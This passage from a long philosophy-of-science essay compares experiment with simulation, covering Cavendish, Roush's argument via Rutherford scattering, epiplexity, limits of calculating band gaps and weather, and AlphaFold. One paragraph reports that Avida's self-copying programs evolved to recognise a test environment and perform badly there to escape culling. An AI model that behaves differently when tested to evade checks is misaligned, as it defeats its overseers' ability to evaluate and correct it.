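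Someone who only filmed the rod would have seen it drift and swing, but could not have said how much of this the spheres caused. Cavendish kept other influences small. He hung the rod level so that the Earth's pull did not turn it, shut the apparatus in a closed room, and read it through telescopes from outside. He also used ropes and pulleys to move the heavy spheres from one side of the balls to the other, and saw the rod follow. A constant disturbance would push the rod the same way in both positions, so subtracting one reading from the other cancels it. Some disturbances might have changed when the spheres moved, so he tested for those separately. For example, he warmed the spheres with lamps and found that the resulting air currents affected the rod.

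The experiment also separated G from the mass of the attracting body, which observations of falling apples and planetary orbits cannot do. An orbit around the Earth depends on G multiplied by the Earth's mass, so doubling one and halving the other would leave the orbit unchanged. Cavendish knew the mass of his spheres because he could weigh them. From their pull he calculated that the Earth is 5.48 times as dense as water, compared with the modern figure of 5.51.

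### Sciences that mostly watch

The main objection to the idea that knowledge requires intervention comes from astronomy and geology. Astronomers know what stars are made of and geologists know that continents drift, though nobody has moved a star or a continent. The usual reply is that these sciences rely on laws established in the laboratory. For instance, geologists date rocks with decay rates that physicists have measured in samples, and astronomers identify elements in stars by comparing starlight with light from heated gases.

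Astronomers inferred two new elements from the Sun's light, and laboratory work later helped confirm one and rule out the other. In 1868 they found a yellow line in the Sun's spectrum that matched no known element. They suspected a new one, helium, which William Ramsay isolated on Earth in 1895. In 1869 they saw a green line in the Sun's outer atmosphere and, by the same reasoning, proposed another element, "coronium". Around 1940 physicists worked out, with the help of laboratory spectra, that the line came from iron that had lost 13 of its electrons.

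Johannes Kepler and Isaac Newton are a harder test. Kepler found that planets move in ellipses by working through Tycho Brahe's records of Mars, and no laboratory law helped him. In 1619 he added that the square of a planet's period T is proportional to the cube of its average distance r from the Sun. For a circular orbit, the acceleration towards the centre is 4π²r/T², so if T² = kr³,

$$a = \frac{4\pi^2 r}{T^2} = \frac{4\pi^2}{k\,r^2}$$

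which is an inverse-square law. Newton checked it against the Moon, which is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as an apple is. Its acceleration should be 9.8/60², or 0.0027 metres per second squared, and its orbit gives the same value.

But Kepler, who described the orbits correctly, was wrong about their cause. He thought the Sun turned and swept the planets around with it, while something like magnetism pulled them closer and pushed them away. One would expect this kind of error from someone who could only watch the planets. Newton got the cause right partly because he had laws of motion, which drew on experiments with rolling balls, pendulums and collisions. He also swung pendulums filled with gold, lead, wood and other materials to check that gravity accelerates them all equally.

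The reply is right about how Newton worked, but it does not show that he had to work that way. The solar system is unusually easy to learn from by watching. Space has almost no friction, the Sun far outweighs everything else, and the planets lie at many different distances from it, so the variable that matters, distance, varies without intervention. A reasoner that assumes a body's acceleration depends on the bodies around it in the same simple way everywhere could probably infer Newton's law from passive records of enough planets, moons and comets. Bareinboim and colleagues accept that someone who has found the underlying mechanisms, as in Newtonian physics, can calculate an intervention's effects. Engineers did this in 1957, when they put the first artificial satellite into orbit using a law learned largely by watching the sky.

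Scientists can also use natural experiments, in which something other than an experimenter sets the variable. Radio engineers in the 1920s wanted to know what electrified the upper atmosphere, and suspected either ultraviolet light or slower particles from the Sun. They could not block the Sun themselves, but the Moon does so during an eclipse, and it would block slow particles at a different time from the light. During the eclipse of August 1932, the electrification fell when the light did. The doctor John Snow used a natural experiment to study cholera in parts of London in 1854, where two companies supplied water to houses in the same streets. One drew its water from a sewage-polluted stretch of the Thames and the other from further upstream. Cholera killed 315 people per 10,000 houses supplied by the first company and 37 per 10,000 supplied by the second. Snow had to assume that the two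 groups of customers did not differ in some other important way. A randomised trial would have made such a difference very unlikely.

A natural experiment preceded Cavendish's laboratory experiment. In 1774 Nevil Maskelyne measured how far the Scottish mountain Schiehallion pulls a plumb line aside, by comparing the line's direction with the stars from the mountain's north and south slopes. Charles Hutton used this measurement to calculate that the Earth is about 4.5 times as dense as water, a figure nearly a fifth too low. His calculation required the mountain's mass, so he had to estimate the density of the rock inside it.

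## Can a simulation teach us something new about the world?

Maskelyne's measurement implied that the Earth is about 1.8 times as dense as Schiehallion. Hutton assumed that the mountain's rock is 2.5 times as dense as water, so he calculated that the Earth is 4.5 times as dense as water. A modern computer could divide the mountain into millions of blocks and add up their pulls far more precisely. But if the programmer gave every block a density of 2.5, the answer would still be about 4.5.

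A simulation here is a computation that steps a model of a system through time, or from state to state, to answer a question about the system. Roush (2017), in *The epistemic superiority of experiment to simulation*, quotes the American economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1969 that "a simulation is no better than the assumptions built into it". But Simon also pointed out that people can hold correct assumptions and still have no idea what follows from them, so he didn't conclude that simulations are useless.

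A result can be new to us even if our assumptions already implied it. In Conway's Game of Life, a pattern of five live cells called the R-pentomino keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles down. When Conway's group followed it by hand around 1970, Richard Guy noticed that it had produced a glider, a small pattern that travels diagonally across the grid. The rules already implied that gliders could occur, but nobody knew this until Guy saw one.

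People clearly learn what their assumptions imply by running simulations. A result can also be new in the stronger sense that nothing we already believe implies it, as when a geologist first measures the density of a rock. Philosophers disagree about whether simulations can produce results that are new in this stronger sense, and whether they can support conclusions about the world as well as experiments can.

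### Does it matter what the model is made of?

Mary Morgan and Francesco Guala argue that experiments support stronger conclusions than simulations because they use the same material as what the researcher wants to understand. An economist who studies bargaining can pay volunteers to bargain in a laboratory, and the volunteers are people, like the buyers and sellers in real markets. A computer model of bargaining resembles those markets only in form, through rules similar to the ones the economist thinks people follow.

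Wendy Parker and Eric Winsberg reply that the system researchers study must resemble their target in whatever respects affect the answer, and that shared material doesn't guarantee this. A laboratory tank of air and water contains the same materials as a weather system, but forecasters do better with a computer model. Roush adds that mice and petroleum both consist largely of carbon and hydrogen, yet nobody would experiment on petroleum to learn about mice.

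Parke (2014), in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, goes further and argues that neither experiment nor simulation is better in general. Her main example is an experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, all descended from a single cell. After 10,000 generations, the mutation rate in three of them had risen about a hundredfold. Researchers inferred that the same mechanism might raise mutation rates in wild *E. coli* and in *Salmonella*, a close relative, and this inference does depend on what the organisms are made of.

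The bacteria also grew larger in sudden steps. In one population the average cell stayed the same size for 300 generations, grew by more than 25 per cent over the next 100, and stayed the same for another 300. The researchers thought that rare helpful mutations had spread quickly through the population and caused the jumps, and that this might also explain sudden changes in the fossil record. This inference depends on whether helpful mutations were rare and the environment was constant, and hardly at all on whether the fossil species resembled bacteria. So although the experiment supported its other conclusion because the bacteria shared a material with the organisms in question, this one relied only on a shared pattern, which a computer model could also have had.

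Morgan also claims that a simulation can surprise researchers, but only an experiment can confound them, because whatever a model does follows from what its builder put in. Parke answers with Avida, a program in which small self-copying programs compete for processor time. Its users wanted a population that could not adapt, so they tested every mutant in a separate environment and killed any that had improved. The population kept improving anyway, because the programs had evolved to recognise the test environment and perform badly there.

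Avida surprised its users, but they could in principle have traced everything that happened back to the code. By contrast, when Barbara McClintock studied the mottled colours of maize in the 1940s, she discovered that some genes move from one place on a chromosome to another. Geneticists then believed that genes stay put, so a simulation based on their beliefs would have contained no moving genes. Parke accepts that material systems are arguably better for uncovering hidden mechanisms at this level, but denies that this makes experiments better in general.

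In *Are computer simulations experiments?*, Beisbart (2017) rejects the view that simulations are experiments, a view that would avoid the dispute. He says that in an experiment, a researcher intervenes on a system and observes that same system to learn how it reacts. If a simulation is an experiment, the system must be either the computer or the thing the researcher is simulating.

Parker argues that a researcher who runs a simulation is experimenting on the computer. Beisbart objects that she may submit her program to a network and never know which machine ran it. If the output is "1.2", she may learn something about the surface temperature of a simulated star, but nothing about the state of the circuits. It is even less plausible that she has experimented on the star, since she has done nothing to it. Beisbart thinks instead that simulations can model possible experiments. A cosmologist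 can choose how matter was spread out in the early universe and watch galaxies form, which models an experiment that nobody could perform. This view seems right, and it explains why simulating and experimenting feel so similar. It doesn't settle how well a modelled experiment can stand in for a real one.

### Roush's argument and Rutherford's gold

Roush thinks experiments have a general advantage, but that Morgan and Guala misidentified its source. She compares an experiment and a simulation that address the same question and are run by researchers with the same background knowledge and adequate skill and equipment.

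1. Suppose that the answer to a question about the actual world depends partly on a feature that nobody knows.
2. If the experimenter's sample is of the right kind, it has this feature too, so the feature affects her result whether or not she knows about it.
3. The simulator has to program something in the feature's place. She can only guess, unless she borrows from experiments that have already answered the question.
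4. So the experiment gives a better justified answer than the simulation.

Her example is the work of Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden in Ernest Rutherford's laboratory in Manchester. They fired alpha particles, which are helium atoms without their electrons, at thin metal foils and counted the flashes on a screen. Physicists knew that atoms contain lightweight, negative electrons and enough positive charge to balance them, but not how the positive charge is arranged. In the leading model, J. J. Thomson's, it was spread evenly throughout the atom.

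Imagine that a physicist in 1909 had a modern computer and simulated the experiment with Thomson's atoms. The positive charge of one atom could turn an alpha particle by an angle of at most roughly

$$\theta \approx \frac{U}{E}$$

where E is the particle's energy of motion and U is the energy needed to push it up to the edge of the positive charge. For a gold atom with a radius of 10^−10 metres, U is about 2,300 electronvolts. E is about 5 million, so the angle is less than 0.03 degrees. An electron could not do much either, since an alpha particle is more than 7,000 times as heavy.

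The gold foil was about 0.0004 millimetres thick, or more than a thousand atoms. (Roush describes it as a few atoms thick, but her argument doesn't depend on this.) In the simulation, the tiny deflections would add up at random to about a degree or less. Geiger found that the most common deflection in such a foil was 0.87 degrees, so the simulation would have passed an obvious test.

But if deflections build up only in this way, the chance that a particle turns through more than 90 degrees is about 1 in 10^2,300. In the real foil, about 1 particle in 20,000 turned that far. Rutherford explained this in 1911 by supposing that the atom's positive charge is concentrated in a tiny nucleus. An alpha particle can get so close to a nucleus that U becomes as large as E, and then a single collision can send it back.

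The physicist could have produced large deflections without a nucleus. U is inversely proportional to the radius of the positive charge, so shrinking Thomson's atom about 2,000 times would also make U as large as E. Roush points out that nobody had measured atomic radii at the time, although physicists did have reasonable estimates. Rutherford's explanation was therefore the simplest available, but others were possible. The simulation's outcome depended on what the physicist assumed about the structure of the atom, which nobody knew. Geiger and Marsden did not have to assume anything about it, because their foil contained nuclei even though they had no reason yet to believe in them.

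One of the two conditions in Roush's argument is that the experimenter can interpret the result without knowing the unknown feature. Geiger and Marsden needed to know that their foil was gold and that the flashes came from alpha particles, but not what was inside an atom.

The other condition is that the sample and the target belong to a kind whose members share the unknown feature. Shared material isn't enough, because all gold atoms could have contained the same amount of positive charge but in different arrangements. Physicists had good reason to think that atoms of an element are alike in their unknown properties as well as their known ones. People are much less uniform, so a drug trial on healthy young men may not show how the drug affects an older patient with hepatitis. Manufactured things can also meet this condition. Testers can rate a model of tyre without knowing its secret rubber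 recipe, because the factory makes every tyre of that model the same way.

An obvious objection is that simulations of the weather or black holes are better than any experiment we can do on either. Roush replies that she is comparing a simulation with the experiment that would answer the same question if we could do it. The reply is fair, but it makes her conclusion less useful to a forecaster, who has to choose among the methods available.

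The person running the simulation might also try many models of the atom instead of guessing one. She would then learn what each one predicts, as Thomson and Rutherford did with pencil and paper, but she still wouldn't know how alpha particles actually scatter.

A more serious objection is that unknown factors can spoil an experiment as well as help it. A stray magnetic field might have bent the alpha particles on their way to the screen. Roush answers that a skilled experimenter checks for magnetic fields. She adds that a disturbance nobody has thought of limits the cases to which the result applies, while the simulator still has no answer at all. This is true, but an experimenter who doesn't know about the disturbance won't know about the limits either, and can be confident and wrong. The experiment's advantage is therefore only as secure as the experimenter's grounds for thinking that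 both conditions hold.

Roush agrees that a simulation can be just as good as an experiment when we already know everything relevant. Parke gives the example of the angle between the bonds in a molecule. Chemists know enough about bonding to calculate how the angle changes when one familiar atom replaces another, so an experiment would add expense but little knowledge. Parke also says that experiments tend to be better when we know very little, so she and Roush disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Roush identifies more exactly when experiments have the advantage.

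Some cases fall in between, such as simulations of how a protein folds. Biologists know a lot about the protein's atoms but have to approximate the forces between them. They check the simulation against quantities they can measure, such as the speed of folding and the final shape. When Roush wrote, experiments could not follow the intermediate shapes atom by atom. If the measurable quantities match, biologists have some reason to trust the simulated intermediate shapes, though that trust comes largely from the measurements.

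Roush's argument gives a reason to keep the last official stocks of the smallpox virus, which some people have wanted to destroy since health authorities eradicated the disease in 1980. The stored virus has properties that nobody has discovered, and a simulation based on present knowledge would leave them out. Destroying the virus would therefore rule out answers to questions researchers have not yet thought to ask, though the danger of an accidental release may outweigh this concern.

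### The data processing inequality

Information theory has a theorem that supports Simon's remark. Suppose that X is some fact about the world, Y is everything a reasoner has to go on, and Z is the output of a computation that uses only Y, perhaps with some random numbers. The data processing inequality states that

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

Here I(X;Y) is the mutual information between X and Y, the average number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. So Z carries no more information about X than Y does.

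Suppose a geophysicist who wants to know the radius of the inner core has made only one measurement, which provides one bit of information about the radius. However elaborate a simulation she runs on that measurement, the output will carry at most one bit of information about the radius. To learn more, she needs another measurement or another premise. The simulation's input includes everything that went into the program, so if she uses the laws of elastic materials to interpret an earthquake record, those laws and the evidence for them count as part of the input.

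The inequality can seem to imply more than is true. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with AlphaZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind published in 2018. AlphaZero received the rules of chess but no human games. It started with a neural network that assessed positions at random. Before each move, the program searched ahead, using the network to estimate which sequences of moves were promising. After each game, training adjusted the network to better predict the moves the search had favoured and the final result. The improved network then guided the search in later games.

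After about 44 million games against itself, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. It won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. Its network contained tens of millions of adjustable numbers, though the rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and the training method is also short to describe. Finzi and colleagues ask where all the information in the network came from.

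By the usual measures, the network contains hardly any information. A short program generates all of it, so its Kolmogorov complexity is small. A short program could even play chess perfectly by working backwards from every possible finished game and always choosing the best move for whichever side is to play. But there are so many possible games that no computer could ever finish the calculation. The usual measures assign nearly the same information to the rules and the perfect strategy because they ignore how long it takes to compute the strategy from the rules.

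### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that takes this time into account. It uses the same sum that compared the physics program with the picture program for the falling apple, namely the length of a program plus the bits needed to correct its predictions. They add a time limit T and choose the program P that makes

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(D)}\right]$$

as small as possible among all programs that run within the limit. |P| is the program's length in bits, P(D) is the probability it gives to the data D, and 𝔼 is the average over the data that the source might produce. The length of the best program is the epiplexity of the data. It measures how much structure a reasoner with that much computing time can extract, while the other term measures what still looks random.

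Data have high epiplexity if a long program predicts them so much better than a short one that the improvement outweighs the extra length. A long series of coin tosses has low epiplexity, because no program can predict it better than a very short one that gives each side a probability of one half. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 also has low epiplexity, because a very short program predicts it perfectly.

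Measured by epiplexity, computation can create information. Finzi and colleagues tested this with rows of 64 cells, each on or off. At each step, a rule updates every cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. They ran several rules for 48 steps from many starting rows, and trained neural networks to predict the last row from the first. Rule 15 makes a simple repeating pattern, which the networks soon learned. Rule 30 produces apparent disorder, and the networks made no progress. Rule 54 produces small patterns that move and collide, and the networks kept improving as they trained. All three rules are equally short and ran for the same number of steps, but only rule 54 produced much epiplexity.

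The Game of Life shows why a reasoner with less computing time may need to know more. With enough time, a reasoner can predict any finite pattern using a very short program that applies Conway's rules repeatedly. A faster way to predict a glider's position is to use the fact that it moves one cell diagonally every four steps. If nothing gets in its way, it will be 250,000 cells further along after a million steps, which takes one division to work out instead of a million updates of the grid. But this shortcut works only for gliders. To predict a crowded grid quickly, a reasoner would need a catalogue of many patterns and the results of their collisions, which is much longer than the rules.

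Finzi and colleagues have not proved that the Game of Life meets their formal definition of this effect. Their evidence again comes from rule 54. Networks that predicted the row 64 steps ahead in one go gained epiplexity with more computing power. Above a certain level of computing power, networks that wrote out every fourth row on the way did better, and the epiplexity suddenly fell. The researchers think these networks had probably learned to apply the rule itself, so they no longer needed the shortcuts.

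The measure is new and has weaknesses. Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from the training of neural networks. Their quick method usually gives a figure several times higher than their more rigorous one. They prove that, given a standard assumption from cryptography, epiplexity can grow without limit as the data gets longer, but they guarantee only logarithmic growth. The evidence for large amounts of epiplexity comes from the neural networks. Still, the central idea is convincing, because AlphaZero's network contains something useful that the rules alone do not give a player.

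### Why both results can be true

The data processing inequality and the claim about epiplexity concern different quantities. The inequality is about mutual information, which is how much a reasoner with unlimited computing power could learn about a separate fact X from Z. Epiplexity is the amount of structure that a reasoner with limited time can find in some data, whether or not the data is about anything else. Rule 54, for example, creates plenty of structure, but as far as anyone knows, nothing in nature follows it.

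AlphaZero could discover which chess openings are strong because this follows from the rules. It could not have discovered which openings people prefer, or who was world champion in 1972, however many games it played against itself, because the rules are compatible with any answer. Similarly, more computing power would have made a simulation of Thomson's model of the atom more precise without correcting its wrong predictions.

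Computation can still lead to new knowledge about the world if we can compare its results with observations. To apply Bayes' rule, we need to know how probable each hypothesis makes the evidence, and a simulation can calculate this when nobody can work it out by hand. Beisbart describes a cosmologist who simulates the growth of galaxies, finds that the result does not match the real universe, and concludes that one of her starting assumptions was wrong.

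In 1983, astronomers knew that most of the matter in the universe is invisible, and many suspected that it consisted of neutrinos with a small mass. Simon White, Carlos Frenk and Marc Davis simulated such a universe that year. Fast-moving neutrinos smoothed out the smaller clumps of matter, so very large structures formed first. By the time galaxies could exist, the matter was far more clustered than galaxies are in surveys of the sky. The surveys already contained evidence against the neutrino hypothesis, but astronomers needed the simulation to recognise it. The simulation did not show what the invisible matter is, and physicists still do not know.

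## If the laws are known, can everything else be calculated?

The simulated universe of neutrinos failed because one of its assumptions was false. A reasoner who knew the true laws of nature would not have that problem, and might hope to calculate everything else from them. In 1814 Laplace imagined an intellect that knows every force in nature and the position of every object at one moment, and can analyse it all. Nothing would be uncertain to it, he wrote, and it would see the future as clearly as the past. Laplace thought people could never come close to this, and he used the idea to explain why they need probability.

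Quantum mechanics has since weakened the claim, because it gives only probabilities for some events, such as when a particular radioactive atom will decay. But reasoners usually meet other obstacles first. The calculation may take too much computing power, small errors in the reasoner's description of the present may grow until the forecast is useless, or the reasoner may lack facts about the present that can't be derived from the laws.

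### The cost of an exact answer

Dirac wrote in 1929 that physicists already knew the laws behind the whole of chemistry, and that the only difficulty was that the equations were "much too complicated to be soluble". The band gap of a crystal is a good example. Electrons in a crystal can have energies only within certain ranges, called bands. In a semiconductor or an insulator, a gap separates the highest filled band from the empty band above it. The width of this gap determines which light a solar cell can absorb and what colour an LED gives off. In silicon, the gap is about 1.1 electronvolts (eV) wide.

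In principle, the gap follows from the Schrödinger equation,

$$\hat{H}\,\psi(\mathbf{r}_1, \ldots, \mathbf{r}_N) = E\,\psi(\mathbf{r}_1, \ldots, \mathbf{r}_N)$$

where r₁ to r_N are the positions of N electrons and E is their total energy. The wavefunction ψ gives the probability of finding the electrons in any particular arrangement. Ĥ is a rule that accounts for the electrons' motion, their attraction to the nuclei and their repulsion from one another. Because of the repulsion, nobody can solve the equation for one electron at a time. As Smidt (2026) notes in *Physics Is Different*, physicists can solve it exactly for hydrogen, but even helium requires approximation.

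Salt has 28 electrons for each pair of sodium and chlorine atoms. Suppose that a computer stores their wavefunction on a coarse grid with 10 points in each dimension. Each electron has three coordinates, so the computer needs

$$10^{3 \times 28} = 10^{84}$$

numbers, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Electrons are interchangeable, which reduces the count by a factor of about 10^29, but that still leaves more than 10^54. The physicist Walter Kohn, in his *Nobel Lecture*, called this an "exponential wall".

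Chemists have better methods than a grid. They list the ways of distributing the electrons among a limited set of states and work out how much each arrangement contributes. *Breaking the Quadrillion Determinant Barrier in Numerically Exact Configuration Interaction* (Shayit, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reports such a calculation for the 12 electrons of one magnesium atom. With 100 available states there are about 10^15 arrangements, and the calculation took 8.6 hours on 1,500 nodes of a supercomputer. The answer is exact only for those 100 states. Distributing 28 electrons among the same states would give nearly five billion times as many arrangements.

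However, a problem with a huge number of possibilities is not necessarily hard. Loos, Damour and colleagues (2024) stress in *Go Green* that only a tiny fraction of the arrangements contribute significantly to the energy. Another example is a cluster of iron, molybdenum and sulphur atoms in nitrogenase, the enzyme that turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Researchers had long treated a 113-electron model of this cluster as a target for quantum computers. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, estimated the model's energy on ordinary computers to within about 1 kilocalorie per mole, the usual standard for useful chemistry. They realised that the electrons have many competing states but that each is fairly simple, so the main task was to rank them. The final estimate relies on extrapolation, and their best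 strict upper bound was still almost 9 kilocalories per mole above it. The model also leaves out most of the surrounding protein and the motion of the atoms.

### Cheaper answers and their errors

For most materials, physicists use density functional theory, or DFT. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Kohn proved that the density of the electrons at each point in space determines their lowest total energy. On the coarse grid, the density of salt's electrons takes 1,000 numbers instead of 10^84. But the form of one term in the energy, the exchange-correlation functional, is unknown. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) says that users have to choose among hundreds of approximations to it.

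The simplest approximation, LDA, treats the electrons around each point as part of a uniform cloud. It underestimates band gaps by about half. Better functionals help, but the usual way of reading the gap off a DFT calculation would generally give the wrong answer even with the exact functional. The gap depends on the energy it takes to add or remove an electron. The GW method calculates these energies more directly and accounts for how the other electrons rearrange around an added charge.

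Computing time grows roughly as N³ for DFT and N⁴ for GW, where N is the size of the system. If a material with 100 electrons takes one minute with DFT and 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours) with GW, a material with 1,000 electrons would take about 17 hours with DFT and about 19 years with GW.

Großmann, Thieme and colleagues (2025), in *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory*, compared band gaps calculated with several GW variants to measured ones. They started with 472 materials and used several million processor-hours, but could complete the most advanced variant for only 101, all with six or fewer atoms in the repeating unit. That variant's average error was about 0.3 eV, or 15 per cent of a 2 eV gap. Even the best practical methods therefore cannot reliably predict the band gap of an arbitrary new material to within 1 per cent.

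Some of the agreement is also lucky. For diamond, the calculated band gap was 5.64 eV and the measured one 5.5 eV. But the calculation ignores atomic vibrations, which reduce the gap by about 0.4 eV, and comes close only because another error nearly cancels this one.

The calculations were nevertheless good enough to cast doubt on some measurements. For barium oxide they gave 4.07 eV, while the experiment on the list gave 4.8 eV. Großmann and colleagues found two older experiments with values close to 4.1 eV, and signs that the surface of the newer sample was contaminated. The calculation gave them a reason to question the newer measurement, but they relied on other observations to decide which one to believe.

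Machine learning has greatly improved the accuracy of calculations that take little computing time. In *A data-driven approach for systematic correction of electronic bandgaps*, Carvalho, Marif and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict the difference between a DFT result and the measured gap. They compared the corrected results with GW results for 132 materials. PBE and HSE06 are two common functionals, and HSE06 takes more computing time.

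| Method | Cost (PBE = 1) | Average error in eV |
|---|---|---|
| PBE | 1 | 1.13 |
| HSE06 | 100 to 1,000 | 0.46 |
| PBE with learned correction | about 1 | 0.41 |
| HSE06 with learned correction | 100 to 1,000 | 0.35 |
| GW | 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.28 |

The table makes the corrected methods look slightly more accurate than they are, because the network was trained on more than a quarter of these materials. For materials outside the training set, the error of corrected PBE was 0.48 eV. That is impressive for so little computation, but not always accurate enough for a practical decision. For example, the best gap for a simple solar cell is between about 1.0 and 1.5 eV. Of 73 materials with measured gaps in that range, corrected PBE predicted a gap within it for only 31.

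The network learned the correction from measurements of several hundred materials, not from the laws. Training it on a larger but less reliable collection of measurements gave worse results. Published measurements of a single material typically span a range of 0.2 eV, so researchers would need better experiments to confirm an error much smaller than that.

Luise and colleagues at Microsoft developed Skala, a functional that gets its information almost entirely from theory. They trained a neural network on about 400,000 energy differences that they had calculated with slow, accurate methods. Skala's error on a standard set of molecular energies is 2.8 kilocalories per mole, which is lower than that of the leading functionals in a class that needs more computation, but still above the target of about 1. This test does not measure how well Skala would predict band gaps. Like AlphaZero's network,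 Skala stores the results of a great deal of computation in a form that is quick to use.

Quantum computers might get past this limit, because n quantum bits, or qubits, can represent a state that takes 2^n numbers to write down. Present machines are far too small and error-prone. Ajith, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SlaKoNet-VQD*, used an IBM quantum computer to calculate a single energy in a simplified model of aluminium that an ordinary computer can solve exactly, and were off by about 0.37 eV. *Quasiparticle quantum simulation of materials with the Bethe-Salpeter equation* (2026) estimates that one demanding calculation for diamond, accurate to 0.1 eV, would need about 66,000 error-corrected qubits, each made up of many physical qubits.

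In *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry*, Koh, Gratsea and colleagues (2026) estimate that a future quantum computer with millions of physical qubits could handle each of seven difficult molecular systems in at most nine days. But even if the quantum computer cost only $7,000 an hour, which is optimistic, ordinary computers would be cheaper for six of the seven. The quantum computer might be cheaper for the nitrogenase cluster, depending on which method the ordinary computer uses and how one extrapolates the cost of that method.

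None of this rules out a better method. There is no known proof that the band gaps of real materials are hard to calculate. A more capable reasoner might find shortcuts that physicists have missed, but knowing the laws does not guarantee that any exist.

### Errors that grow

In 1961 the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz reran part of a computer simulation of the weather. He typed in 0.506, a number from an earlier printout, but the computer had originally stored it as 0.506127. The program applied the same laws both times. The new run followed the old one at first, then drifted away from it, and after a couple of simulated months the two no longer resembled each other.

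Systems that behave like this are called chaotic. While an error is small, it grows on average as

$$\delta(t) = \delta_0\, e^{t/\tau}$$

where δ₀ is the error at the start and τ is the Lyapunov time, in which the error grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. If a forecast becomes useless when its error reaches Δ, it lasts for

$$T = \tau \ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

If the initial error is a thousandth of Δ, the forecast lasts for 6.9 Lyapunov times, because ln 1,000 is about 6.9. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast to 13.8 Lyapunov times, and another thousandfold improvement extends it to 20.7. Each improvement is at least as hard as the last but adds only another 6.9 Lyapunov times.

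Whether this matters depends on τ. For the orbits of the inner planets, τ is about five million years, so a thousandfold improvement adds around 35 million years. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead even though the solar system is chaotic. In the atmosphere, errors in large weather patterns double in roughly a day and a half, which makes τ about 2.2 days, so a thousandfold improvement would add 15 days at most.

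The real gain is probably smaller, because errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow much faster. Lorenz pointed out in 1969 that this could limit how far ahead weather can be forecast, however good the measurements are. Suppose that an error takes five days to spread from medium-sized weather systems to ones twice as large, and that each earlier doubling in size took 63 per cent as long as the next, as a standard theory of turbulence suggests. Working backwards, the steps take 5 days, 3.1 days, 2 days and so on, and the infinite series adds up to only 13.5 days. Measuring smaller eddies would add only shorter steps at the beginning. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated from detailed simulations that day-to-day weather outside the tropics is predictable for about two weeks, and that a tenfold reduction in today's initial errors would add up to five days to useful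 forecasts. Chaos still allows some long-range predictions, such as that next July in Berlin will be warmer than next January.

Machine learning has recently changed how forecasters do the calculation. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute. It was more accurate than the leading physics-based model on about 90 per cent of the measures in DeepMind's tests. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run its own machine-learning model alongside its physics-based one since 2025.

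But these models rely on observations in two ways. DeepMind trained GraphCast on 39 years of past weather, which the European Centre had reconstructed from observations and a physical model. Each new forecast also has to start from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state, which forecasting centres build from tens of millions of measurements a day by satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations. Without new measurements, these estimates would soon be too inaccurate to use.

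Learned models have also reopened the question of the two-week limit. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted GraphCast's starting conditions until its forecasts matched what had later happened, and found that the forecasts then stayed useful for more than 30 days. Real forecasters cannot make this adjustment, because they don't yet know the later weather. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig found that another learned model, Pangu-Weather, failed to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors. A model that lacks this growth will make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

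### Facts that no law supplies

Even with unlimited computing power and no chaos, a reasoner would still need to know which physical system to model. The band gap physicists quote for silicon is that of a perfect crystal, but real silicon contains impurities. Replacing one atom in every ten million with phosphorus makes silicon conduct electricity several hundred thousand times better at room temperature. The Schrödinger equation can be used to calculate the phosphorus's effect, but it holds whether or not phosphorus is present, so it can't reveal whether a particular piece contains any. Smidt writes that the equations of physics "describe everything, and therefore almost nothing in particular" to explain why physicists need models, but her remark also applies to this problem.

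A cubic centimetre of this silicon contains about 5 × 10^15 phosphorus atoms, and specifying all their positions would take roughly 10^17 bits. But an engineer who wants to know how well the piece conducts needs little more than the number of phosphorus atoms, which one electrical measurement can supply. Missing facts are therefore often easy to obtain, provided that somebody can make the measurement.

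The name of someone's first cat is a purer case. Laplace's intellect could work it out from the positions of all the atoms in the owner's brain. A reasoner who knows only the laws and a few things about the owner has to guess. Knowing which cat names are popular in the owner's country would improve the odds, but if the most popular name belongs to one cat in fifty, the best guess will still be wrong 98 per cent of the time. Once the reasoner has used all the available clues, more thought cannot help, but asking the owner could.

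### AlphaFold

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is a leading example of prediction replacing measurement. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Experiments in the 1960s showed that the order of the amino acids is often enough to fix the shape. Many people thought calculating the shape was hopeless, because if each of 100 amino acids could take just three positions, the chain would have 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, possible shapes. Biologists instead measured shapes with X-rays, magnetic resonance and electron microscopes, which could take months or years for one protein.

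Every two years since 1994, a competition called CASP has tested methods of predicting protein shapes, using proteins whose shapes experimenters have determined but not yet published. In 2020 the second version of AlphaFold placed the backbone of a typical protein to within about 1 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method was off by 2.8 ångströms. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute have since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Two of AlphaFold's developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

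To predict a protein's structure, AlphaFold first searches databases for related proteins in other species. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes together with a mutation in the other that preserves the fit, so positions that change together are probably close in space. A neural network uses such clues to estimate how every pair of amino acids is related, then places the atoms in three dimensions. AlphaFold feeds the result back through the network several times to refine it. None of these steps involves solving the Schrödinger equation or simulating how the chain folds.

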